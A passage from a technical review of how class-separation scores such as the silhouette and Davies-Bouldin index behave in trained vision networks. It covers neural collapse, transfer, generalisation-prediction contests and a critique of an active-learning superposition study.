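These experiments used a single data set size and moderately large supervised networks, mainly ResNet-50, with a check on Inception v3. Kornblith and colleagues point out that larger training sets with more classes might weaken the trade-off, because more of their classes would also appear in later tasks.

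### Neural collapse

The extreme case of class separation is a layer in which all images of a class have the same activation vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that classifiers move towards this state when training continues after they have stopped making mistakes on the training images. They trained three types of network on seven image collections, 480 networks in all, and described four changes in the last layers:

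- The activation vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, after subtraction of the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle between the class means follows from simple algebra. With C classes of equal size, the centred means add up to zero. If each has length r and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

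C r² + C(C − 1) r² c = 0

which gives c = −1/(C − 1). For three classes this is −1/2, so the means are 120 degrees apart. For ten classes it is about −0.11, and for a thousand it is almost 0. No arrangement of equally spaced directions can have a lower cosine.

All three measures then show the best possible separation. The distance a(i) from an image to the others in its class is 0, so every silhouette is 1. The spread of every class is also 0, so the Davies-Bouldin index is 0. With centred vectors, the cosine-similarity histogram has one bar at 1 for same-class pairs and one at −1/(C − 1) for different-class pairs.

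But a layer can get a perfect score even if it has lost every feature that varies within a class. In the earlier example of a layer that encodes "cat", "fur" and "indoors", complete collapse would give every cat the same activation vector, whether furry or hairless, indoors or outdoors. No probe or other method could then recover fur or indoors from the layer. Features that follow from the class would remain readable, such as wheels if every truck has them.

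Neural collapse, as defined by Papyan and colleagues, fixes the arrangement of the class means only up to a rotation. The means therefore need not align with individual neurons, and each neuron may still respond to many classes.

The abstract nonetheless lists "better interpretability" among the benefits of collapse. This refers to the simple final geometry, in which the classifier picks the nearest class mean. That makes the network's last step easier to describe but does not explain how the earlier layers recognise a cat. The experiments on benefits measured test accuracy and robustness to small adversarial changes in the pictures. Between the point of zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, by an average of 0.5 percentage points across all 21. The exceptions include two of the three networks on ImageNet, where DenseNet's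 accuracy fell from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent.

Some researchers still consider collapse desirable. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on textures, describes its ideal model as one with low within-class variance and high test accuracy.

### How far collapse goes in practice

Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, without distorting the images. Even so, collapse was far from complete on the harder datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in these results is about 0.0001 for the handwritten digits of MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet.

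Kornblith and colleagues computed the same ratio for their own networks, which they stopped at the epoch with the best accuracy. It was 21.2 for softmax, 9.0 for label smoothing and 2.7 for the score penalty. In their softmax network, class separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 and then fell, while with the other objectives it kept rising or levelled off. The effect of longer training therefore differs between networks.

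The features of new images may not collapse along with those of the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the original finding but reported a "failure of test collapse" for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a ResNet-50 on a dataset of birds and another of celebrity faces, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps.

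Complete collapse is thus a limiting case, and most published networks have only partly collapsed. The degree of collapse depends on the difficulty of the task, the objective and the length of training. A difference in any of these can be enough to make two networks' separation scores differ.

### Later work on collapse and transfer

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, looked for benefits of collapse as well as drawbacks. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. In each network, they trained an encoder to resist collapse and followed it with a projector, whose two fixed-weight layers encourage collapse. They used the vectors from both parts for transfer to new classes and for detecting outliers, which are images that belong to none of the training classes.

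| Network | Part | Within-class variability | Transfer error (%) | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed part was worse for transfer and better for detecting outliers. The second result makes sense because an unfamiliar image is easier to detect when the known classes occupy little of the feature space. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, because the projector also comes later in the network and has fixed weights. But Harun and colleagues also found that training with cross-entropy gave a transfer error 17.7 points lower than training with squared error, which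 agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' results.

Supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together, shows the same pattern. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), embeddings with no within-class variance had the lowest classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

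Other results seem to show the opposite. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) summarises two of the main earlier studies. Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that collapse can extend to new images and classes, and argued that this helps explain why transfer works. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that preventing some of the collapse during training improves transfer.

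The two findings are compatible because they concern different classes. A network transfers well to car models if its vectors separate car models, so compactness of the new classes helps almost by definition. Making the training classes compact, however, can remove differences that the new task needs. Most published separation scores use the training classes, so a higher score does not guarantee richer features.

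### Encoders trained without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar vectors to two distorted copies of the same photograph. Their training does not directly optimize for compact classes, yet simple classifiers trained on their vectors often work well. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) explains this by separating the variance that matters for a decision from the rest.

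The usual measure of compactness in this line of work divides the total variance of two classes by the squared distance between their means:

V_ij = (v_i + v_j) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

For two equally spread classes, this is about half the square of their Davies-Bouldin ratio. The directional version keeps only the variance of class i along the line that joins the two means:

Ṽ_ij = (variance of class i along that line) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

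The usual and directional measures give different results for the two Gaussian classes from the synthetic tests, which have means 6 apart and variance 1 in every dimension. The usual measure is 2d/36 in d dimensions, so it rises from 0.11 in 2 dimensions to 28 in 512. The directional measure stays at 1/36, or 0.028, and the accuracy of the best classifier doesn't change either.

If the class means are known, an image is misclassified only when its position along the line between the two means passes the halfway point. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most 4Ṽ_ij, whatever the shape of the classes. For the Gaussian classes this bound is 11 per cent, well above the true error of 0.13 per cent, because it must also hold for distributions with much heavier tails. When the means are estimated from a few labelled images, the total variance also matters, but less so as the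 number of images grows. This may partly explain why greater separation helped Kornblith and colleagues' networks relearn their classes from few examples.

Luthra and colleagues found that the directional measure fell sharply across several kinds of self-supervised training, while the total within-class variance stayed large. The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index can therefore be poor for such a network even when a simple classifier does well on its features.

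The spread within classes may also contain other features. Luthra and colleagues prove that if a layer has a small directional measure Ṽ for two independent labellings, such as colour and shape, the direction that separates the colours must be nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the shapes. Red objects include both circles and squares, so if the shape direction leaned towards the colour direction, the difference between circles and squares would add to the variance of red objects along the colour direction. If the class means are equally far apart in both labellings and Ṽ is 0.01 for colour, the cosine between the two directions is at most 2√0.01, or 0.2.

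On synthetic pictures with independent shape, size, colour and pattern, self-supervised encoders placed these properties in nearly orthogonal directions. This form of feature separation can occur with poor scores when objects are labelled by one property at a time, because objects of the same colour, for example, are still spread out by shape, size and pattern. Natural photographs rarely have such independent properties.

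### Batch normalisation and the Davies-Bouldin index

Batch normalisation, which is common in vision networks, subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) used the Davies-Bouldin index to measure how batch normalisation affects class separation.

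They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, with its classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network with and without batch normalisation, using four random starts for each version. For 15,000 training images, they took the activations after each ReLU, average-pooled every channel, scaled each vector to length 1, and computed the index using the class labels as groups.

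| Network | Batch normalisation | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Yes | 100.00 | 99.20 ± 0.10 |
| Small network, MNIST | No | 100.00 | 99.15 ± 0.07 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 99.99 | 85.99 ± 0.32 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | No | 99.98 | 79.44 ± 1.06 |

Potgieter and colleagues plot the Davies-Bouldin index for each layer. It was generally lower (better) with batch normalisation, and in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 the classes were almost perfectly separated. In layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16, however, the networks without batch normalisation had the better index, so a study that scored only one of these layers would have concluded that batch normalisation made class separation worse.

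The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. Potgieter and colleagues repeated the measurement using k-means clusters instead of class labels. On MNIST, the networks with batch normalisation then had slightly worse values in every layer except the last.

They suggest that purer clusters help explain why networks with batch normalisation do better on new images. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, but the two versions of VGG-16 also used different learning rates, 0.001 with batch normalisation and 0.0001 without. On MNIST, the index differed between networks with and without batch normalisation, even though their test accuracy differed by no more than the variation between random starts. Batch normalisation also gives every channel its own learned scale, and this scaling alone can change the index. They did not examine what individual channels respond to.

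Harun and colleagues compared batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, in VGG17 networks with nearly equal error on the training classes (12.5 and 12.6 per cent). The encoder with batch normalisation had more compact classes, with within-class variability of 1.40 against 2.18, but its features again transferred less well, with an error of 52.0 per cent against 41.9. The network with group normalisation also used weight standardisation, so the difference may not be due to normalisation alone.

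### Mixing the classes on purpose

In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Nicholas Frosst, Nicolas Papernot and Geoffrey Hinton trained networks to classify images correctly while keeping the classes mixed in the hidden layers.

Their measure of mixing imagines that each image picks a neighbour at random, with closer images more likely. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour has the same class:

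loss = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j≠i, same class} e^(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} e^(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/T) ]

Here b is the number of images, and the temperature T sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. In the four-point example with T = 10, the loss is 0.16 for classes A and B and 3.16 for the labels "small" and "large". Unlike the silhouette score, the loss can be low for a class that consists of several distant clumps, as long as each clump contains only that class. Frosst and colleagues used the temperature that gives the lowest loss.

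During ordinary training of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixing between classes in the last block dropped sharply at first. It then rose again in every layer except the block's output layer, where it kept falling. The proposed explanation is that the earlier layers learn features that several classes share, and only the output layer has to sort images by class. On MNIST, where the classes are easy to tell apart from the pixels, mixing decreased during training instead.

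Average test accuracy rose when training rewarded class mixing in all hidden layers while still penalising wrong answers. It went from 98.82 to 99.16 per cent on MNIST and from 90.25 to 91.06 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, over four runs each, and from 89.71 to 89.90 per cent on CIFAR-10 over 100 runs. An automatic search over 64 training runs, in which either mixing or separation could be rewarded, also selected a strong reward for mixing.

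These gains are small, and the networks had no other regularisation, so the reward may simply have had the same effect as methods such as dropout. Frosst and colleagues also did not test whether single neurons became easier to understand. But the experiment does show that poor class separation in a hidden layer is not a fault in itself, since the networks trained to separate classes less classified new images at least as well as the others.

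## Studies of many trained models: do the scores predict anything?

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately varied class separation by training networks with nine different objectives. Another way to test the scores is to collect hundreds of networks that differ in ordinary ways, such as depth, width and batch size, and check whether the scores predict which ones do better on new images. The best evidence for comparing networks by class separation comes from a contest that took this approach at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2020.

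### The contest

A network's generalisation gap is its error rate on new images minus its error rate on the training images. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) asked each team for a program that takes a trained network and its training images and returns a single number, which should be higher for networks with a larger gap. The organisers had trained all the networks to almost zero error on the training images, so ranking them by gap was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

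The contest used 550 networks in eight sets, according to Mouton's 2024 thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*. The networks in a set share a dataset and a general design but differ in hyperparameters, settings such as depth, weight decay and dropout. Teams could download two sets, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A public leaderboard used two more sets, and the final ranking used the remaining four.

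The contest score is based on pairs of networks. For each pair, let V_μ record which network has the higher value of the team's measure, and V_g which has the larger gap. The score is

100 × min_O [ I(V_μ; V_g | O) / H(V_g | O) ]

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing V_μ reduces uncertainty about V_g, and H is the uncertainty about V_g when V_μ is unknown. O is a set of hyperparameters to hold fixed, usually two, so that the score compares only networks that share those settings. Taking the minimum over the choices of O guards against correlations that arise only because both quantities vary with a hyperparameter. For example, deeper networks might have both a lower Davies-Bouldin index and a smaller gap, so that the index predicts the gap across all pairs but not among networks of equal depth. The score would then be 0.

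These scores look low to anyone used to correlations. If a measure orders a share p of the pairs correctly in every group, and there are no ties, the formula becomes

score = 100 × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

A measure that does no better than guessing scores 0, one that gets 75 per cent of pairs right scores 18.9, and one that gets 90 per cent right scores 53.1. The formula has the same value for p and 1 − p, so a measure that gets 75 per cent of pairs backwards also scores 18.9. The score therefore shows how much a measure reveals about the gap but not whether high values go with large gaps or small ones.

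### The winning measure

Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma won with the product of two quantities, described in their 2020 paper *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. One is the Davies-Bouldin index of a layer's activations, grouped by class label. They computed it on small batches of training images and averaged the results. The index usually worked better when they averaged each class's ratios with all other classes instead of keeping only the largest, as the standard version does.

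The other quantity is the network's error rate on mixed images. Natekar and Sharma averaged two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and checked whether the network still predicted that class. This tests the network's outputs, not the geometry of its activation space.

The table shows the results for the two quantities, separately and together, on the downloadable sets. Sharpness, an older measure included for comparison, is based on how much small changes to the weights affect the network's performance.

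| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin, generic version | 1.76 | 7.98 |
| Davies-Bouldin, adapted to the sets | 25.22 | 22.19 |
| Error on mixed images | 0.00 | 22.75 |
| Product of index and error | 0.00 | 32.05 |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 |

The generic index, meant for networks of unknown design, uses the first layer after max-pooling, which keeps the highest activation in each small window. By the formula for p, its scores of 1.76 and 7.98 correspond to ordering about 58 and 66 per cent of pairs correctly. The adapted index uses the third layer from the end, and its scores correspond to 79 and 77 per cent. Changing the layer therefore turned an index that was barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10 into a clearly informative one. But Natekar and Sharma chose the layer knowing the data and architectures, and they did not report the adapted index alone on the final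 sets.

Published comparisons usually use the penultimate layer, but Natekar and Sharma did not expect it to work well, because its classes may be compact in every fully trained network, whether or not the network generalises. They also tried the silhouette score and found that it worked less well than the Davies-Bouldin index, but they gave no figures.

On the four final sets, the product had these scores:

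| Training images | Networks | Range of test accuracy (%) | Score | Equivalent share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96 | 58.4–73.9 | 43.99 | 87 |
| Pets | 48 | 44.8–51.8 | 12.59 | 71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90.4–93.6 | 9.24 | 68 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84.4–93.1 | 25.86 | 79 |

The average is 22.92, so the product had predictive power on networks that the winners had never seen. It is unclear how much of that power came from the Davies-Bouldin index. On SVHN, multiplying by the index raised the score of the mixed-image error from 22.75 to 32.05, but on the downloadable CIFAR-10 set the product scored 0.

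Even a measure that orders 79 per cent of network pairs correctly gets about one pair in five wrong, which leaves much room for error when a researcher compares only two networks.

The contest also tested predictions of accuracy, not of how a network represents features. Natekar and Sharma call good representations "untangled", meaning that the classes are easy to separate. They did not examine whether networks with a lower Davies-Bouldin index had fewer polysemantic neurons.

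### Does a ratio make architectures comparable?

Natekar and Sharma chose the Davies-Bouldin index partly because it is a ratio of distances. They argue that average distance to the class centre fails when networks have layers of different shapes, but a ratio "is easily comparable across models with different architectures".

A ratio removes uniform scale, but not other changes that the next layer can undo, such as rescaling a single channel. The contest networks have no skip connections, so each ReLU channel can have its own scale without affecting the output. Some were trained with weight decay and others without, which is one reason their channels might differ in scale.

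Using a ratio does not remove the effect of width either. In the synthetic tests, doubling the number of neurons by adding ones that carry only noise makes the Davies-Bouldin index about 1.4 times as high. Widths also differ by a factor of two in the downloadable CIFAR-10 set, where the last convolutional layer has either 256 or 512 filters.

The contest score partly controls for these distortions because it holds hyperparameters fixed. If the index followed only width, it could not distinguish networks of the same width, and the minimum would be 0. The good scores are therefore evidence that the index can contain information about accuracy despite these distortions, but they do not show that a given value means the same thing in different architectures.

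### Later work on the same networks

The organisers released the networks after the contest, and other researchers used them to test new measures. Mouton lists average scores on the four final sets. The highest is 24.18, for a method by Schiff and colleagues that tracks how accuracy changes as training images are mixed in different proportions. The winning product scored only slightly lower, at 22.92. Two other measures that Natekar and Sharma submitted, both based on margins, scored 13.93 and 9.29.

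Mouton warns that scores from after the contest are less trustworthy, since researchers could then tune their methods on the final sets. During the contest, each team had three attempts at these sets, and Natekar and Sharma used theirs for three different measures.

Citing the organisers' review, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), Mouton also reports that the winners' performance dropped by 41 per cent on the final sets. This figure seems to compare two different measures. A 41 per cent drop is the difference between the 38.9 that Natekar and Sharma's best margin measure averaged on the leaderboard sets and the product's 22.9 on the final sets. The product averaged 23.9 on the leaderboard sets, so its performance hardly changed.

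A margin is the shortest distance that an image, or its activation vector in some layer, has to move before the network changes its answer. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) reports that ordinary margins measured on images fail to predict test accuracy on most of the contest sets. Nearly every image has a decision boundary nearby, but often in a direction that has nothing to do with the data. In MNIST, for example, changing border pixels that are black in every training image can be enough to reach a boundary.

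Mouton and colleagues therefore measured the distance only along directions in which the training images vary a lot. For an image x, with f_i the score of its own class and f_j that of another class, the distance is approximately

d(x) = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖(∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)) Pᵀ‖

The gradients ∇f measure how the class scores change with each pixel, and the rows of P are the first three to eight principal components of the training images, depending on the dataset. The method then refines this estimate in small steps and averages the distances over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. Mouton and colleagues report that these constrained margins generally predict accuracy better than other margins, including those in hidden layers. They did not tune the method on the final sets.

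Constrained margins also avoid the scaling problem of the Davies-Bouldin index. They depend only on the images and the class scores the network computes from them, so rescaling a channel and compensating in the next layer does not change them. They are therefore an alternative for predicting accuracy that does not depend on how a network arranges its activation space, but for the same reason they cannot show whether the network gives each feature its own neuron.

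### Subclasses inside a class

Silhouette scores can also measure how well a network separates groups that the training labels do not distinguish. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. The flowers superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. *Intraclass clustering* (Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2021) trained networks to recognise only the superclasses, then tested whether the activations still separated the classes within them.

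For each subclass, they took the training images of its superclass and computed the subclass's mean silhouette in every layer, using cosine distance. They averaged the five highest layer values and took the median over all 100 subclasses. A network gets a high score if it places roses near each other and away from tulips, even though both were labeled "flowers" in training.

They computed this score for 192 residual networks that varied in eight hyperparameters. To compare it with test performance, they used a version of Kendall's rank correlation that compares networks differing in only one hyperparameter, then averages the results over all eight. The correlation was 0.70, so the score ordered about 85 per cent of these pairs correctly. The sharpness measures they tested on the same networks had correlations between 0.37 and 0.47.

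The correlation was 1.00 when only data augmentation varied and 0.86 when only learning rate varied, but 0.38 when only width varied. Another of the paper's measures based on distances within a layer also had a low correlation for width, 0.44, while two measures based on single neurons reached 0.81. This fits the finding that the number of dimensions affects distances, although wider networks could also differ in other ways.

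Separating subclasses can make the classes less compact. Suppose class A consists of two images of roses at (−1, h) and (1, h) and two of tulips at (−1, −h) and (1, −h), with h > 0. Class B has the same shape, 10 units to the right.

| | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the subclasses | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Silhouette of the classes | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Davies-Bouldin index of the classes | 0.28 | 0.63 |

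Moving roses away from tulips improves the subclass score and worsens both class scores. The variance of a class is the average variance within its subclasses plus the variance of the subclass centres, so moving the subclasses apart increases the class variance if the variance within each subclass stays the same.

The conflict is not inevitable, because subclass silhouettes depend only on relative distances inside one class. Shrinking the whole class towards its centre makes it more compact but leaves the roses just as distinct from the tulips. Something similar may happen near the end of real networks. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that their two measures of variance within classes dropped sharply in the penultimate layer, but their two subclass measures did not.

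The variance measures also predicted generalisation, but networks with more variation within classes tended to do better, which is the opposite of what a preference for compact classes suggests. One of these measures divides a neuron's standard deviation within a class by its standard deviation over all images, then averages the 30 highest ratios for each class. Its correlation with test performance was 0.73 for the superclass networks, 0.82 for 192 residual networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 labels, and 0.84 for 144 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.

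This need not contradict the contest results. The ratio covers only a few neurons per class, chosen from the whole network, so the same network can still have compact classes in a given layer. But the contest score ignores the direction of the relationship between the index and accuracy. Natekar and Sharma argue that compact classes help networks generalise, yet their scores would be equally high if a lower index went with worse accuracy. Testing their argument would also require the sign of the correlation in each set.

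Subclass scores come closer to measuring features than ordinary class scores do, because the network was not trained on the subclass labels. In one network, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found a neuron that had learned to distinguish rockets from the rest of their superclass. But their measure compares rockets only with that superclass, so the neuron might also respond to something unrelated, such as a kind of flower.

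### Silhouettes as a guide to choosing an encoder

To sort unlabelled images, researchers often use a network trained on other data to encode each image as a vector, then cluster the vectors. Without labels they cannot check the clusters, so a score that predicts their quality would be useful. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) tested the silhouette score for this purpose in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*.

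The study used ResNet-50 and ViT-B networks trained on ImageNet, some with labels and others with one of four self-supervised methods. It ran these networks on 26 datasets, grouped the resulting vectors with several clustering algorithms, and computed the silhouette score and adjusted mutual information for each grouping. The silhouette score describes the clusters the algorithm found, not the true classes. Adjusted mutual information measures how well those clusters match the true classes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

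The two numbers were strongly correlated, and more so when Lowe and colleagues reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP before computing the silhouette score. UMAP, like t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbours together but not to preserve distances. It also gave better clusters than PCA or the original vectors with nearly all the clustering algorithms, and the results were about equally good with any number of dimensions between 5 and 200. Lowe and colleagues take this as a sign that trained networks place images on a curved surface of low dimension, where distances through the surrounding space can mislead.

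The silhouette score was not a good guide in networks with random weights, so Lowe and colleagues warn against using it early in training. They also mention an earlier study by Xu and colleagues that found the score inconsistent.

The correlation pools results from all datasets and encoders, so it may largely reflect how hard the datasets are. On a nine-class selection of ImageNet pictures, all four ResNet-50 encoders had an adjusted mutual information of 69 or 70 per cent. On a collection of 10,000 plant and animal species, no encoder exceeded 10 per cent on a closely related measure. A score could therefore correlate well with clustering quality by distinguishing only easy datasets from hard ones, without helping anyone choose between two encoders for the same images. Wang and Ye's theorem does not guarantee a correct ranking of two encoders, because their groupings come from different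 activation spaces.

The best encoder also depends on the images. On datasets close to ImageNet, the self-supervised encoders matched the true classes less well than the supervised ones, by 9.8 percentage points on average. On very different images, such as textures, faces and microscope slides, they did better than the supervised ones by 4.1 points. Both averages leave out one self-supervised method, which needs further training before it works well on whole images. Training the self-supervised encoders further on ImageNet labels raised their results by 11.1 points on the datasets close to ImageNet and lowered them by 5.8 points on the very different ones. This resembles the trade-off that Kornblith and colleagues found between separating the training classes and transferring to new ones.

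Lowe and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score to estimate how well a model will handle a new, unlabelled collection. They call this use unvalidated and advise checking the estimate on a small labelled sample. The check can also show whether an encoder has grouped the images by a property other than the one labelled. In SVHN, for example, the labels give the digit in the centre of each picture, but the clusters corresponded more to the colour and font of the digits.

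## A published comparison: ResNet-18 with and without active learning

Devkar (2024), in *Superposition Through Active Learning Lens*, used all three measures to test whether a vision network has less superposition when active learning concentrates its training on the images that are hardest for it. The study compares two versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained with and without active learning. The version trained with active learning had mostly worse scores, and Devkar concluded that it had more superposition, contrary to the hypothesis.

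### The hypothesis and the training

Active learning reduces the cost of labelling images. Researchers train a network on a small labelled sample, use it to decide which of the remaining images would improve it most, and pay to have only those labelled.

Devkar explains the hypothesis most plainly in a forum version of the paper, *superposition through active learning lens*. Images that a network classifies with low confidence probably lie near the boundary between classes, so training on them first should focus the network on difficult features. Images it already classifies with confidence would mostly add redundant features. Leaving them out should free up space, and with fewer features to store, the network would need less superposition.

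To find the uncertain images, Devkar used a rule called least confidence, which gives each image x the score

s(x) = 1 − P(ŷ | x)

Here ŷ is the class with the highest predicted probability, and P(ŷ | x) is that probability. If the network gives an image a probability of 0.40 for "cat" and less for every other class, the score is 0.60. An image with 0.98 for "truck" scores 0.02. The rule selects the images with the highest scores.

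Devkar ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The baseline network started from pre-trained weights with a new final layer and trained on the full dataset for 20 epochs.

The active-learning network trained in ten loops. On CIFAR-10, the first loop used 5,000 random images. The network then classified the other 45,000, and the 5,000 images it classified with the lowest confidence became the training batch for the next loop. On Tiny ImageNet, each batch had 10,000 images.

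Ten such loops use up the whole dataset, so the active-learning network also trained on the easy images, although the hypothesis depends on leaving them out. Both networks trained on the same images, but in a different order and probably a different number of times. This design can show whether the training schedule matters, but not whether a network develops fewer features if it never trains on the redundant images.

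### Where the scores disagree

The last column of the table shows which network each score favours if we read it as Devkar does.

| Dataset | Score | Baseline | Active learning | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mean cosine | 0.885 | 0.927 | Baseline |
| CIFAR-10 | Silhouette | 0.212 | 0.189 | Baseline |
| CIFAR-10 | Davies-Bouldin | 1.551 | 1.542 | Active learning |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mean cosine | 0.310 | 0.254 | Active learning |
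| Tiny ImageNet | Silhouette | −0.348 | −0.399 | Baseline |
| Tiny ImageNet | Davies-Bouldin | "much lower" | no value in the text | Baseline |

On CIFAR-10, the Davies-Bouldin index is 0.6 per cent better with active learning. Devkar calls the two values quite similar and relies on the other scores.

Devkar takes a high mean cosine similarity with a low standard deviation to indicate more superposition, and a broader spread to indicate more distinct features. On CIFAR-10, the active-learning network had the higher mean and the narrower spread. On Tiny ImageNet, it had the lower mean, which suggests less superposition by this rule. Its spread was slightly narrower, which suggests more superposition, but Devkar describes that difference as not substantial. Devkar nonetheless concludes that active learning produced more superposition on both datasets.

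The rule also gives an odd result across datasets. It would imply that the CIFAR-10 baseline, with a mean of 0.885, has far more superposition than the Tiny ImageNet baseline, with a mean of 0.310, although the Tiny ImageNet baseline has to distinguish twenty times as many classes with the same architecture. This gap between datasets is about ten times as large as the gaps between the two training methods.

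Devkar also inspected t-SNE plots, in which the classes overlapped more after active learning. In CIFAR-10, cats were the most scattered class and the one the sampling rule picked most often, which can only refer to the earlier loops because every image eventually entered training. Devkar takes this pattern as a sign that concentrating on uncertain images makes features less distinct. But cats may be hard to tell from other animals, which would explain both the uncertainty and the scatter.

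The last evidence is a set of images generated to strongly activate four units in the final convolutional layer. The images for the active-learning network looked noisier and more crowded. Devkar warns that one cannot compare units in two models directly because they do not respond to the same features. This warning is right and also applies to the scores, since each network has its own activation space.

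Devkar deserves credit for publishing a result that contradicted the hypothesis. The disappointing performance of active learning agrees with earlier work on the same architecture and datasets. *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (Hu, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) found that ordinary active learning with a ResNet-18 did no better than random sampling.

### Neurons or images

Devkar describes the histograms as showing the similarity between what different neurons have learned, which would mean comparing columns of the activation table. But Devkar interprets them as comparing rows, which represent images, and takes a high mean as a sign that feature vectors of different classes overlap. The silhouette score, which Devkar treats as corroboration, also compares images.

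Comparing images and comparing neurons can give different results. In the four-point example, the images have a mean cosine similarity of 0.333, while the two neurons, with responses (3, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 5), have a cosine similarity of 0.

Comparing neurons would not have measured superposition either. Rotating the example by 45 degrees makes the second neuron respond equally to both classes, but the cosine between the two neurons is still 0.

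### Other explanations for the differences

If the histograms compare images, their means also give a lower bound on the similarity between different classes, which Devkar does not report. Same-class pairs make up about a tenth of all pairs on CIFAR-10. Even if they all had a cosine of 1, different-class pairs would need a mean of at least 0.872 in the baseline and 0.919 in the active-learning network to produce the overall means. So on average, the feature vectors of images from different classes pointed in nearly the same direction in both networks.

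This suggests that all activation vectors share a large common component, as the four example points do after (10, 10) is added to each. If the differences between images are at right angles to this component, lengthening the component by 28 per cent would raise the mean cosine from 0.885 to 0.927 without changing the other two scores. A shift in the mean could therefore account for the entire difference in cosine similarity on CIFAR-10.

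On Tiny ImageNet, the cause could be sparser activations. In a layer of unpooled random noise with a ReLU, the mean cosine falls from 0.310 to 0.254 when the share of active neurons falls from 49 to 41 per cent. Devkar does not report sparsity for either network.

The amount of training may also have differed. Twenty epochs on CIFAR-10 amount to a million image presentations. Ten loops of 5,000 images match that only if the network trains on each batch 20 times, and the forum version doesn't give the number of passes. If each loop used only its new batch, the last loop trained the network on the images that had been easiest for it. The starting weights may have differed too, since Devkar mentions pre-trained weights only when describing the baseline.

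Training in stages can lower a network's accuracy on new images even when it eventually sees all the training images. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then continued on all of them. With the Adam optimizer, it reached 74.4 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 78.0 per cent for a network trained on all the images from the start. With plain gradient descent, the figures were 51.7 and 56.2 per cent. Both networks fitted their training images equally well, and a few epochs on the first half were enough to reduce accuracy on new images.

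Ash and Adams name active learning as a case where it matters whether training continues from earlier weights. Hu and colleagues retrained their network from scratch in every round because continuing from the previous round's weights gave worse results in preliminary experiments. Devkar seems to have carried the weights over from loop to loop, so the staged training may have hurt the network regardless of which images the rule picked. Ash and Adams started from random weights, so the size of the effect may differ for a pre-trained network.

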